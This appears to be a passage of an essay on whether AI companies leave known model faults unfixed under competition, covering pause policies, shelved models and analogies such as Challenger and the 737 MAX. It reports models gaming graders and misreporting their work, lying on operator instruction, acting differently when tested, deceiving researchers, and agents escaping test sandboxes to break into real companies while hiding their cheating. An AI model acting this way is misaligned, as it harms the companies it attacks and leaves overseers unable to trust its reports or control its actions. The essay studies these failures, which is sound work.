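Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, describes a failure that began with a mistake in training. Some exercises in which the model operated a computer through its screen accidentally rewarded it for guessing login details, and the model began to cheat in related ways in exercises it had not trained on. Anthropic checked every exercise of this kind and removed the faulty ones from future training runs, but in September 2026 it released the model that had already trained on them.

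This case also passes, but narrowly. Anthropic knew about the problem and could presumably have reduced it by repeating part of the training, which would have taken time and money. But little of the habit may have remained. Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. When Anthropic's staff used the finished model, monitoring caught it working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of cases.

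Companies will also probably have to keep fixing faulty exercises. In a September post about its models' break-ins during security tests, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in training gets harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove exercises that reward bad behaviour.

Another failure in the same system card may be harder for a market to correct. Businesses that build products on Claude give it standing instructions, and some of these tell it to lie. Mythos 5.1 followed such instructions more often than other recent Claude models when it judged the lie to be fairly harmless. Anthropic knew this at release, and its earlier models show that training can produce a more honest model, though perhaps not without giving up something else that customers like. Because the business paying for the model is asking for the lie, fixing the failure could even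 lose the developer some sales, and the person who hears the lie may never find out.

Anthropic openly acknowledges that it sells models with known faults. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in one chapter that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and in another that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. After the break-ins, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with "low" for the next model in the series but objected strongly to another of Anthropic's risk judgements.

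If they are right, leaving these faults in place may have been sensible, since fixing them could have taken more resources than it was worth.

### Eight months into a one-year forecast

Greenblatt estimated that within a year the exact problems in the April article had about a 70 percent chance of being greatly reduced and about a 45 percent chance of being virtually eliminated. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work. These forecasts cover tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for Opus 4.6. He thought similar misalignment would very likely persist on the work that is hardest to check.

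Many of the results since then have been good. The rate of dishonesty on the code summary test fell from 65.2 percent for Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6 percent for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. Fable 5.1 then falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than previous models. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models also did well in Gray Swan's December test.

The results for Fable 5.2, released in November, are more mixed. After seeing that it rarely cheated in scenarios built to test for cheating, peralice gave it a task from a public benchmark with flawed scoring, and raised the target to one that was hard to reach honestly. Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of the work outside the part of the program that the benchmark measured, and tailored its code to the test cases. peralice tentatively concluded that the model lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does,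 and that only a narrower kind of cheating had fallen sharply.

Models also still quit early. Kowalski (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that, by Anthropic's own figures, Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63 percent of research tests. This differs from overselling, since a model that admits to stopping misleads nobody, but it resembles the problem Greenblatt was most confident developers would fix.

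Test scores may also make the newest models look better than they are. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, looks at how often Claude models behave differently because they think they are being tested. Anthropic estimates this by having an AI investigator examine a model's internal workings during an audit and a second AI score the evidence. Anthropic found such an effect in 32 percent of transcripts for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how large the effect is, or even whether it makes the model behave better or worse. The drop in Fable 5.2's cheating when peralice told it about the test suggests that the effect can be large.

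With four months left, Greenblatt's first forecast looks likely to come true, at least for work that is fairly easy to check, but the second looks doubtful. Tests that stay the same from year to year cannot settle either forecast, because Greenblatt expects the problems to appear at the limits of what models can do, and those limits keep changing.

### Three out of eight

Eight of these failures appeared in models that companies released. (Google's training run with the misplaced penalty does not count, because it contributed to no product.)

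| Failure | Known at release? | Known way to reduce it? | Left in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 cheating on tests | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overselling their work | Unclear | Yes, but slow and partial | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 hacking impossible tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in METR's tests | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Fable 5.1's training on guessing login details | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the next training run |
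| Fable 5.1 stating falsehoods on instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5.2 misdescribing its own solutions | No sign of it | Unclear | Too early to say |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash cheating in Gray Swan's test | Unclear | Yes | Too early to say |

Three of the eight cases pass all three tests, and all are Anthropic's. This probably has more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how careless it is. The first test requires evidence that a company knew about the failure, which mostly comes from the company's own reports. A failure that a company never looked for would not pass, so this count makes companies that don't look appear better. The three cases are also fairly mild, and the oldest dates from the spring of 2026, too recent to show whether Anthropic will keep tolerating them.

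Gemini 3.8 Flash could become another example. Google may not have known at release how often the model cheated, but it can know now, and two rivals have shown that much lower rates are possible.

None of the eight failures clearly lacked a known way to reduce it, although the cheating by o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have. If the second test required a complete fix, probably none of the eight would pass. The best candidate for a failure without a remedy is o3's tendency to follow the grader, which grew during training, but nobody has shown how much of it remains in the models people use.

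## Have AI companies paid to correct problems when rivals did not?

A list of released failures leaves out the models that companies repaired or held back. Those cases test the third step of the pessimists' argument, about who pays for a correction and who benefits. As the example with three developers showed, that step allows for fixes that customers will pay for. Evidence against it would be a company giving up more than it could expect to get back when no rival had to do the same.

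Most of the decisions outsiders can examine come from Anthropic and OpenAI. By early 2026 both had listed their rivals' behaviour in their safety policies as a possible reason to relax those policies, but both still slowed down later that year.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an early version, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if development outpaced the company's safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability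 levels and the safeguards each would require.

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", Axios reported. The earlier promise depended only on Anthropic's safeguards, but this one also depends on Anthropic's own judgment of how close its competitors are.

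Anthropic (2026) said the new version of its policy drew on two years' experience and would keep what had worked while making the company's decisions more transparent. It was blunter with Business Insider, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic also argues in the policy that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* quotes part of this argument.

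The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and that the text had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The author accepts that many people nevertheless thought Anthropic had committed to pausing even if rivals did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In the post's LessWrong discussion, a critic replied that Anthropic's employees had never described the commitment as conditional on what rivals did. The critic added that the policy could have stated such a condition, and that introducing one now was a massive change. The Wall Street Journal summarized the change as Anthropic diluting its commitments because of competition. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called this summary oversimplified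 but not wrong.

The change required no money or time from Anthropic, and it removed a burden the company might have faced later. Anthropic's stated reason is close to the third step of the pessimists' argument. But a company that weakens a promise has not yet left any particular failure uncorrected, so the episode is better evidence about competitive pressure than about how Anthropic acts under it.

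The safety argument against pausing is harder to dismiss than the competition argument. The three-developer example leaves it out, because there a fix by one developer always makes everyone a little safer. If a careful company pauses and a careless one takes its place, however, everyone is less safe, so even a completely unselfish company would refuse to pause. A LessWrong user, RogerDearnaley, gave rough numbers for this in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If things have about an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, and only 60 percent when somebody else does, Anthropic would lower the odds by stopping alone. But every company that thinks it is more careful than the others can reason the same way, and then none of them stops.

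Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, Axios reported, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, while saying that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic was penalized and its rival was not, but the dispute was over how customers may use a model, not a fault in the model itself.

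The new wording also puts Anthropic in the position of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, because the promise lapses when the race is close. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute blames the companies for the lack of regulation. He told Axios that they had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

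### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had added a similar exception in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do about them. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out that line at once.

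Critics usually leave out the conditions OpenAI set for any adjustment. OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The public acknowledgement is the most useful of these, because it would let outsiders see when a company uses the exception. The check on overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because once a dangerous system is on the market, a second may add little danger and a third even less, so each company could pass the check in turn. If they all stayed just above the least careful company, that company would still set the standard.

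In 2026 OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it said it would rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### OpenAI and Moonshot give something up

In early August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's retreat in February. OpenAI had concluded that Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which its framework committed it to pausing development. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

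On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI said it did this because monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks of developing more capable models. The evidence about Astra was still preliminary. OpenAI's models had also broken into another company's systems during a test in July, but OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that.

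Liu (2026) reports in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI estimates its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the pause to affect later releases but not the next one. Investors were already unhappy. OpenAI's revenue had grown 18 percent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion over the same months.

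OpenAI therefore slowed down while it was behind on revenue and under pressure to catch up. This fits the pessimists' argument less well than caution from a company with a comfortable lead would, because a leading company can fix problems with little risk to its position.

The slowdown was short, though. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, about a month after announcing it, and two more GPT-6 models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the same month.

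OpenAI then made a larger sacrifice. Huxiu's *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model used a configuration mistake to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most advanced models. Eight days later, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

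GPT-6.1's known problems were serious. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. By cancelling it, OpenAI gave up what Gangwar describes as an expected major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. This is the clearest recent case of a company seeing misalignment in a nearly finished product and not selling it. The cancellation also went further than the tests for tolerance require.

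In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did well in Gray Swan's test. If GPT-6.2 replaced the shelved model, customers waited at most two months, and OpenAI could sell GPT-6 Astra, then only weeks old, in the meantime. Customers would also have noticed a model that ignored instructions and opened apps without permission. So the selfish developer in the three-developer example might well have shelved the model too.

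In October the Chinese lab Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. According to The Next Web, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. The aim was to make the model less useful to criminals, not to stop it from misbehaving on its own. Still, anyone can download Moonshot's open models, and users can strip out filters added after training much more easily than they can restore knowledge a model never learned. Moonshot also accepted a lower score in a published comparison, which competition is supposed to make companies avoid.

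### Anthropic's six weeks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Dario Amodei (2026) argued that caution inside each company was not enough, and that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside companies with roughly the access of an employee, democratic governments and industry to set the pace together, and countries to coordinate with China on safety. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators that access.

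In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law and described what Anthropic was doing without one. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

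Amodei said Anthropic delayed the training because it wanted better alignment, and better protection against theft of the model, than it had at the time. No actual or suspected incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic was prepared to postpone the training further. GPT-6.1 was shelved because of a particular fault in a finished model, whereas Anthropic delayed training to lower the chance of faults in a model that did not exist yet. Customers are even less likely to reward that kind of precaution.

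Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it gave up half. In a comment, RogerDearnaley points to other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

However, Anthropic may also gain a good deal in return. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the trick but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit. According to Huxiu, Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus for its November stock market debut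 that its safety research had commercial value. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading when news of Amodei's essay came out.

One morning's share price is weak evidence, since investors may have liked something else in the essay or thought the delay too small to matter. But if caution does pay for itself, it is a better example of Amodei's race to the top than of sacrifice.

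### How much time do the delays buy?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the model he used slightly underestimates this effect.

The figure is so low because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods while the training run waits, and the run can presumably use those improvements when it starts in January. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the same group (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed it.

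The 14-day wait does better, provided that companies keep it up through the whole period of fast progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The first two columns of results below are Lifland's medians and the last is theirs:

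| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Even the longer wait falls well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one they are waiting for. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the statistician Olle Häggström compared Anthropic to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85.

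The estimates all come from one group's model, and the forecasts have wide uncertainty. Counting days also leaves out some of what a delay is meant to achieve. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model better aligned and harder to steal, the model could be safer even if it arrives hardly any later. Lifland himself calls the essay a step in the right direction and thinks the 14-day wait is worth having as practice.

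Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety requires. He thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so slowing down for that long would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek one. Amodei calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they could not.

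Six weeks is closer to what Anthropic loses by the delay, while three days is closer to what everyone gains from it. If a company can give up so much for so little general benefit, a selfish company has even less reason to try restraint on its own.

The two waiting periods also give a rough measure of competitive pressure. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. The company, the date and the method are the same, and the most obvious difference is whether rivals must wait too. If that explains the gap, Anthropic is willing to do by itself about a fifth of what it would accept under a common rule. Some of the gap could have other causes, since Anthropic calls its version an experiment and may lengthen it. Anthropic's wait is much shorter than Amodei considers necessary, but a simple prisoner's dilemma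 predicts no wait at all.

OpenAI has taken a similar position. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, holds that the company will withhold further scaling alone when it needs to, but cannot make AI development safe without others. On 22 November Pachocki linked to Amodei's first essay and proposed that frontier companies agree on limits to capability, and not cross them until they have much better ways to understand and monitor their models. Two fierce competitors thus asked for much the same thing within about a week, as the models of racing would predict of companies that want to slow down but would lose too much by doing so alone.

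Neither company has yet shown what it would do if the other refused. Anthropic announced its delay only days ago, so it is too early to tell whether rivals will match it, ignore it or use the time to get ahead.

### Decisions that nobody announces

Companies have much more reason to publicize a pause for safety than a decision to leave a fault unfixed. Suppose a company holds back three models in a year but goes ahead thirty other times with a fault it could have reduced. If it announces only the three, it will look careful. Nobody outside the company can work out the real proportion from announcements, however many there are.

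The announced pauses are also hard to interpret. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the six weeks on the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Liu reports the same suspicion about OpenAI in August, when some people online wondered whether "paused for safety" would become the standard explanation for a training run that had gone badly. A third commenter thought an outright pretence was unlikely at Anthropic because someone inside would expose it. An insider probably would expose a flat lie, but would be less likely to expose a delay that was partly convenient.

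In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. The signatories are well placed to know about this pressure, but their statement does not identify any correction that a company skipped because of it.

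Two changes could make the unannounced decisions easier to find. Amodei writes that outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic, where they could see the faults it chose not to fix as well as those it fixed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation would show outsiders what a company knew before it went ahead, if they were allowed to read it.

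## Would a serious accident end the tolerance?

A company can hide a fault in its model much more easily than it can hide a disaster. Optimists can therefore expect accidents to get worse until customers and governments refuse to tolerate them, while people are still able to stop. This argument doesn't require trusting AI companies to be careful.

### Atom bombs and coal

Martin and Clarke made this objection in 2021 while comparing AI takeover scenarios. In the slower scenarios, many people keep deploying dangerous AI for years, even after a series of warning shots. This may be as unrealistic as an alternative history in which the United States and the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons as soon as they built them, and in every war where they might have gained a temporary advantage, until they annihilated each other in the 1950s. In reality, the two countries were bitter rivals but never used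 nuclear weapons against each other.

Martin and Clarke also drew on an argument by Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks. The Cold War produced many near misses. In 1983, for example, a Soviet officer named Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. If each near miss had had an even chance of ending in war, the chance of surviving ten of them would have been about one in a thousand. It is more likely that something held people back as war came closer than that the world was lucky.

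A sceptic could reply that only survivors can count near misses, so the record was bound to look reassuring. Sandberg answers that this bias should have been strongest when the arsenals were largest, because a close call was then most likely to leave nobody to record it. The record should therefore contain few near misses from the height of the Cold War, but it contains many. This is only moderately comforting, since some of these episodes depended on one officer's decision.

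The nuclear comparison holds for AI only if people have already seen a smaller version of the disaster, the harm would follow soon after the bad decision, and people are sure beforehand that the decision would be catastrophic. Nuclear war met all three conditions once Hiroshima had happened and both sides could retaliate.

Martin and Clarke also make a gloomier comparison, saying it would be just as unrealistic to imagine that the whole world stopped increasing its use of coal and oil in the 1960s, when the first plausible evidence of climate change appeared. Fossil fuels brought immediate benefits, while the damage came decades later and fell mostly on other people. AI has already made a lot of money, so whether a serious accident would end the tolerance may depend largely on whether the harm is sudden and obvious, like a nuclear explosion, or gradual, like global warming.

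### Missing and ambiguous warnings

One reply comes from the scenario in *What failure looks like*, where people who stop small failures early may never see a medium-sized one. Similarly, when foresters put out every small fire, dead wood builds up that can fuel a large one.

Whether this applies to AI depends on what causes large failures. If a large failure is a small one that nobody stopped in time, then stopping the small ones also prevents the large ones, and the lack of medium-sized accidents is good news. Christiano worried about a different kind of failure, in which many AI systems go wrong together after a shock. Safeguards that catch one misbehaving system at a time could make ordinary accidents very rare without doing much to prevent this kind of failure.

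Even if a warning comes, people may disagree about what it means. Christiano saw no clear distinction between a system whose proxy has broken down completely and one that was never pursuing the proxy at all. After an accident, some people will blame a misaligned AI and others a careless company, and both may be partly right.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI accidents come from a deep fault that will get worse, and a 90 percent chance that they come from ordinary carelessness. A clear accident, one that is 20 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second, should raise the 10 percent to 69 percent. An ambiguous accident, one that is only twice as likely, should raise it to 18 percent. If the official supports expensive restrictions only above 50 percent, one clear accident is enough, but it would take four ambiguous ones. An official who starts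 at 1 percent would need seven ambiguous accidents, and one clear accident would raise that official's estimate to only 17 percent.

Four accidents are not many, so on these numbers ambiguity delays a response without preventing it. But the calculation assumes that each accident is separate evidence and that the official remembers the earlier ones. Organisations sometimes treat each accident they survive as a reason to worry less.

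### How damaged O-rings became normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where a pair of rubber O-rings should have formed a seal. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had known for years that gas was damaging these rings.

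The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through NASA's records and concluded, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that managers had largely followed the safety rules. Many people had assumed that they broke the rules to keep to their schedule. She attributed the launch decision to the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to accept something it would once have treated as a reason to stop.

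The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. When engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, they investigated, calculated that the ring would have sealed even with deeper damage, and recommended flying again. This gave them a precedent the next time they found damage. Vaughan describes a cycle in which engineers saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, analysed it, and decided that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle's safe return then became evidence for the next decision.

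The damage got worse, but NASA kept flying. In January 1985, soot blew past the first ring in a joint. In April, the first ring in another kind of joint failed to seal at all, and gas damaged the second ring. NASA then formally restricted launches, but waived the restriction before every later flight.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission on the accident, attacked the reasoning behind these decisions. NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail. But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. In Feynman's view, the erosion was a clue that something was wrong, and NASA could not derive a safety margin from it.

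Vaughan found that the warning signs rarely looked alarming at the time. Some were weak, and others were mixed because a flight with damage might be followed by one without. By 1985, damage had become routine. On the night before Challenger took off at 36°F (2°C), Thiokol's engineers argued that the weather was too cold. They could not prove it, because they had seen damage after both cold and warm launches. The commission later counted the undamaged flights as well. All three launches below 61°F (16°C) had damaged O-rings, compared with four of the 21 warmer launches.

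NASA's engineers knew about the damage, so it meets the first condition for a tolerated failure. After several cycles, however, many of them no longer considered it a failure. This probably makes tolerance last longer, because people don't have to keep setting aside their fears.

The disaster did end NASA's tolerance of this fault. The agency grounded the shuttles for 32 months and redesigned the joint. But engineers had also grown used to seeing insulating foam break off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle during launch. In 2003, damage from a piece of foam destroyed the shuttle Columbia and killed seven more people.

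In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a text, such as a web page or an email, so that an AI reading it will follow them. Companies know that their models cannot reliably resist this, but let the models act on what they read anyway. Usually nothing bad happens, so the companies gradually relax their precautions or stop having people check the work. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a comment on Rehberger's essay, Willison asks whether anyone will care about the problem before an attack causes economic harm that makes headlines.

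Prompt injection is in one respect a harder problem than the shuttle's O-rings, because an attacker can wait until an AI controls something worth stealing. A year without a major attack may therefore be even weaker evidence of safety than a year of safe launches was for NASA.

Still, Vaughan was explaining a disaster that had already happened. Organisations accept many small departures from their standards that never hurt anybody, and hardly anyone studies those. Challenger shows how sensible people can tolerate a growing danger, but we can't learn from it how often tolerated dangers end in disaster.

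### The second crash

With the Boeing 737 MAX, regulators did stop using a dangerous product, but only after two disasters.

Boeing decided to build the MAX in 2011, when Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient plane. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee, describes how Boeing tried to save airlines the expense of retraining pilots in simulators. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed that training. The MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor, and the pilots' manuals did not explain it.

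On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Nine days later the US aviation regulator, the FAA, issued an emergency order reminding pilots how to counter the problem. The order was a stopgap, since the software still relied on one sensor. The next month, the FAA estimated that without a proper fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Boeing worked on new software while airlines kept flying the aircraft.

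An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after most of the world had, and did not let it fly again for 20 months. The episode cost Boeing roughly $20 billion.

The second crash killed fewer people than the first, so the death toll does not explain the difference in response. After the first crash, Boeing's defenders could blame Lion Air's maintenance and pilots, and investigators did find faults in both. A similar crash at another airline within five months made that explanation much harder to believe.

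It also helped that regulators could ground the MAX and that airlines could use other planes on most routes. A foreign regulator with much less at stake in Boeing's success acted first. A foreign government could also quickly ban an unsafe American AI model, but if the model was the best available, the country's own companies would lose access to it.

### A rule that rivals accepted

Governments did better with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main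 CFCs by 1999. The members soon strengthened this to a near-total ban, and every country eventually joined.

No deadly accident forced them to act. They also lacked firm proof, as the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). Scientists conclusively tied the Antarctic ozone losses to CFCs only around the time of the signing and in the following months.

Commercial interests made agreement easier. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. It largely dropped its search for substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when it looked likely again. That year it also came out in favour of international limits. American companies expected rules at home anyway and wanted their foreign competitors to face them too. The treaty also stopped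 members from importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, which made staying out less profitable.

The ozone treaty is therefore a less encouraging precedent than it first appears. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would benefit Americans far more than they cost, even if no other country joined. The United States was like a developer that gains from a fix whatever its rivals do, so at least the most important country did not face a true prisoner's dilemma.

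| | Shuttle O-rings | Boeing 737 MAX | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did people agree on the cause? | After the accident | After the second crash | Around the time of the treaty |
| Was there a substitute? | Not for American astronauts | Older 737s and Airbus jets | Within a few years |
| Who could order a stop? | NASA itself | National aviation regulators | National governments, each at home |
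| Who paid for stopping? | NASA, in delayed missions | Mostly Boeing | Mostly companies with many other products |

Certainty about the cause mattered less than one might expect. It came late in all three cases, and governments acted most boldly on CFCs, before they had it. CFCs also had the cheapest substitutes relative to the damage. In the Challenger case there was neither an outside regulator nor a substitute, so stopping was left to the people running the programme. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that pessimists should consider who could order a halt and what they would lose by ordering it, as well as how frightening an AI accident is.

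### Break-ins during security tests

In the summer of 2026, AI companies had some accidents of their own. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports the account of the incident that METR's president, Chris Painter, gave a Senate subcommittee. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, copies of its models working independently, in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that more ambitious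 effort. Cheating on a test, a familiar and often harmless failure, had turned into an attack on another company.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed them. Two of the organisations had not noticed either, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected.

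The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but this did not make it stop. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. This may be a sign of progress, although Anthropic warned against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

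Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by September. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three.

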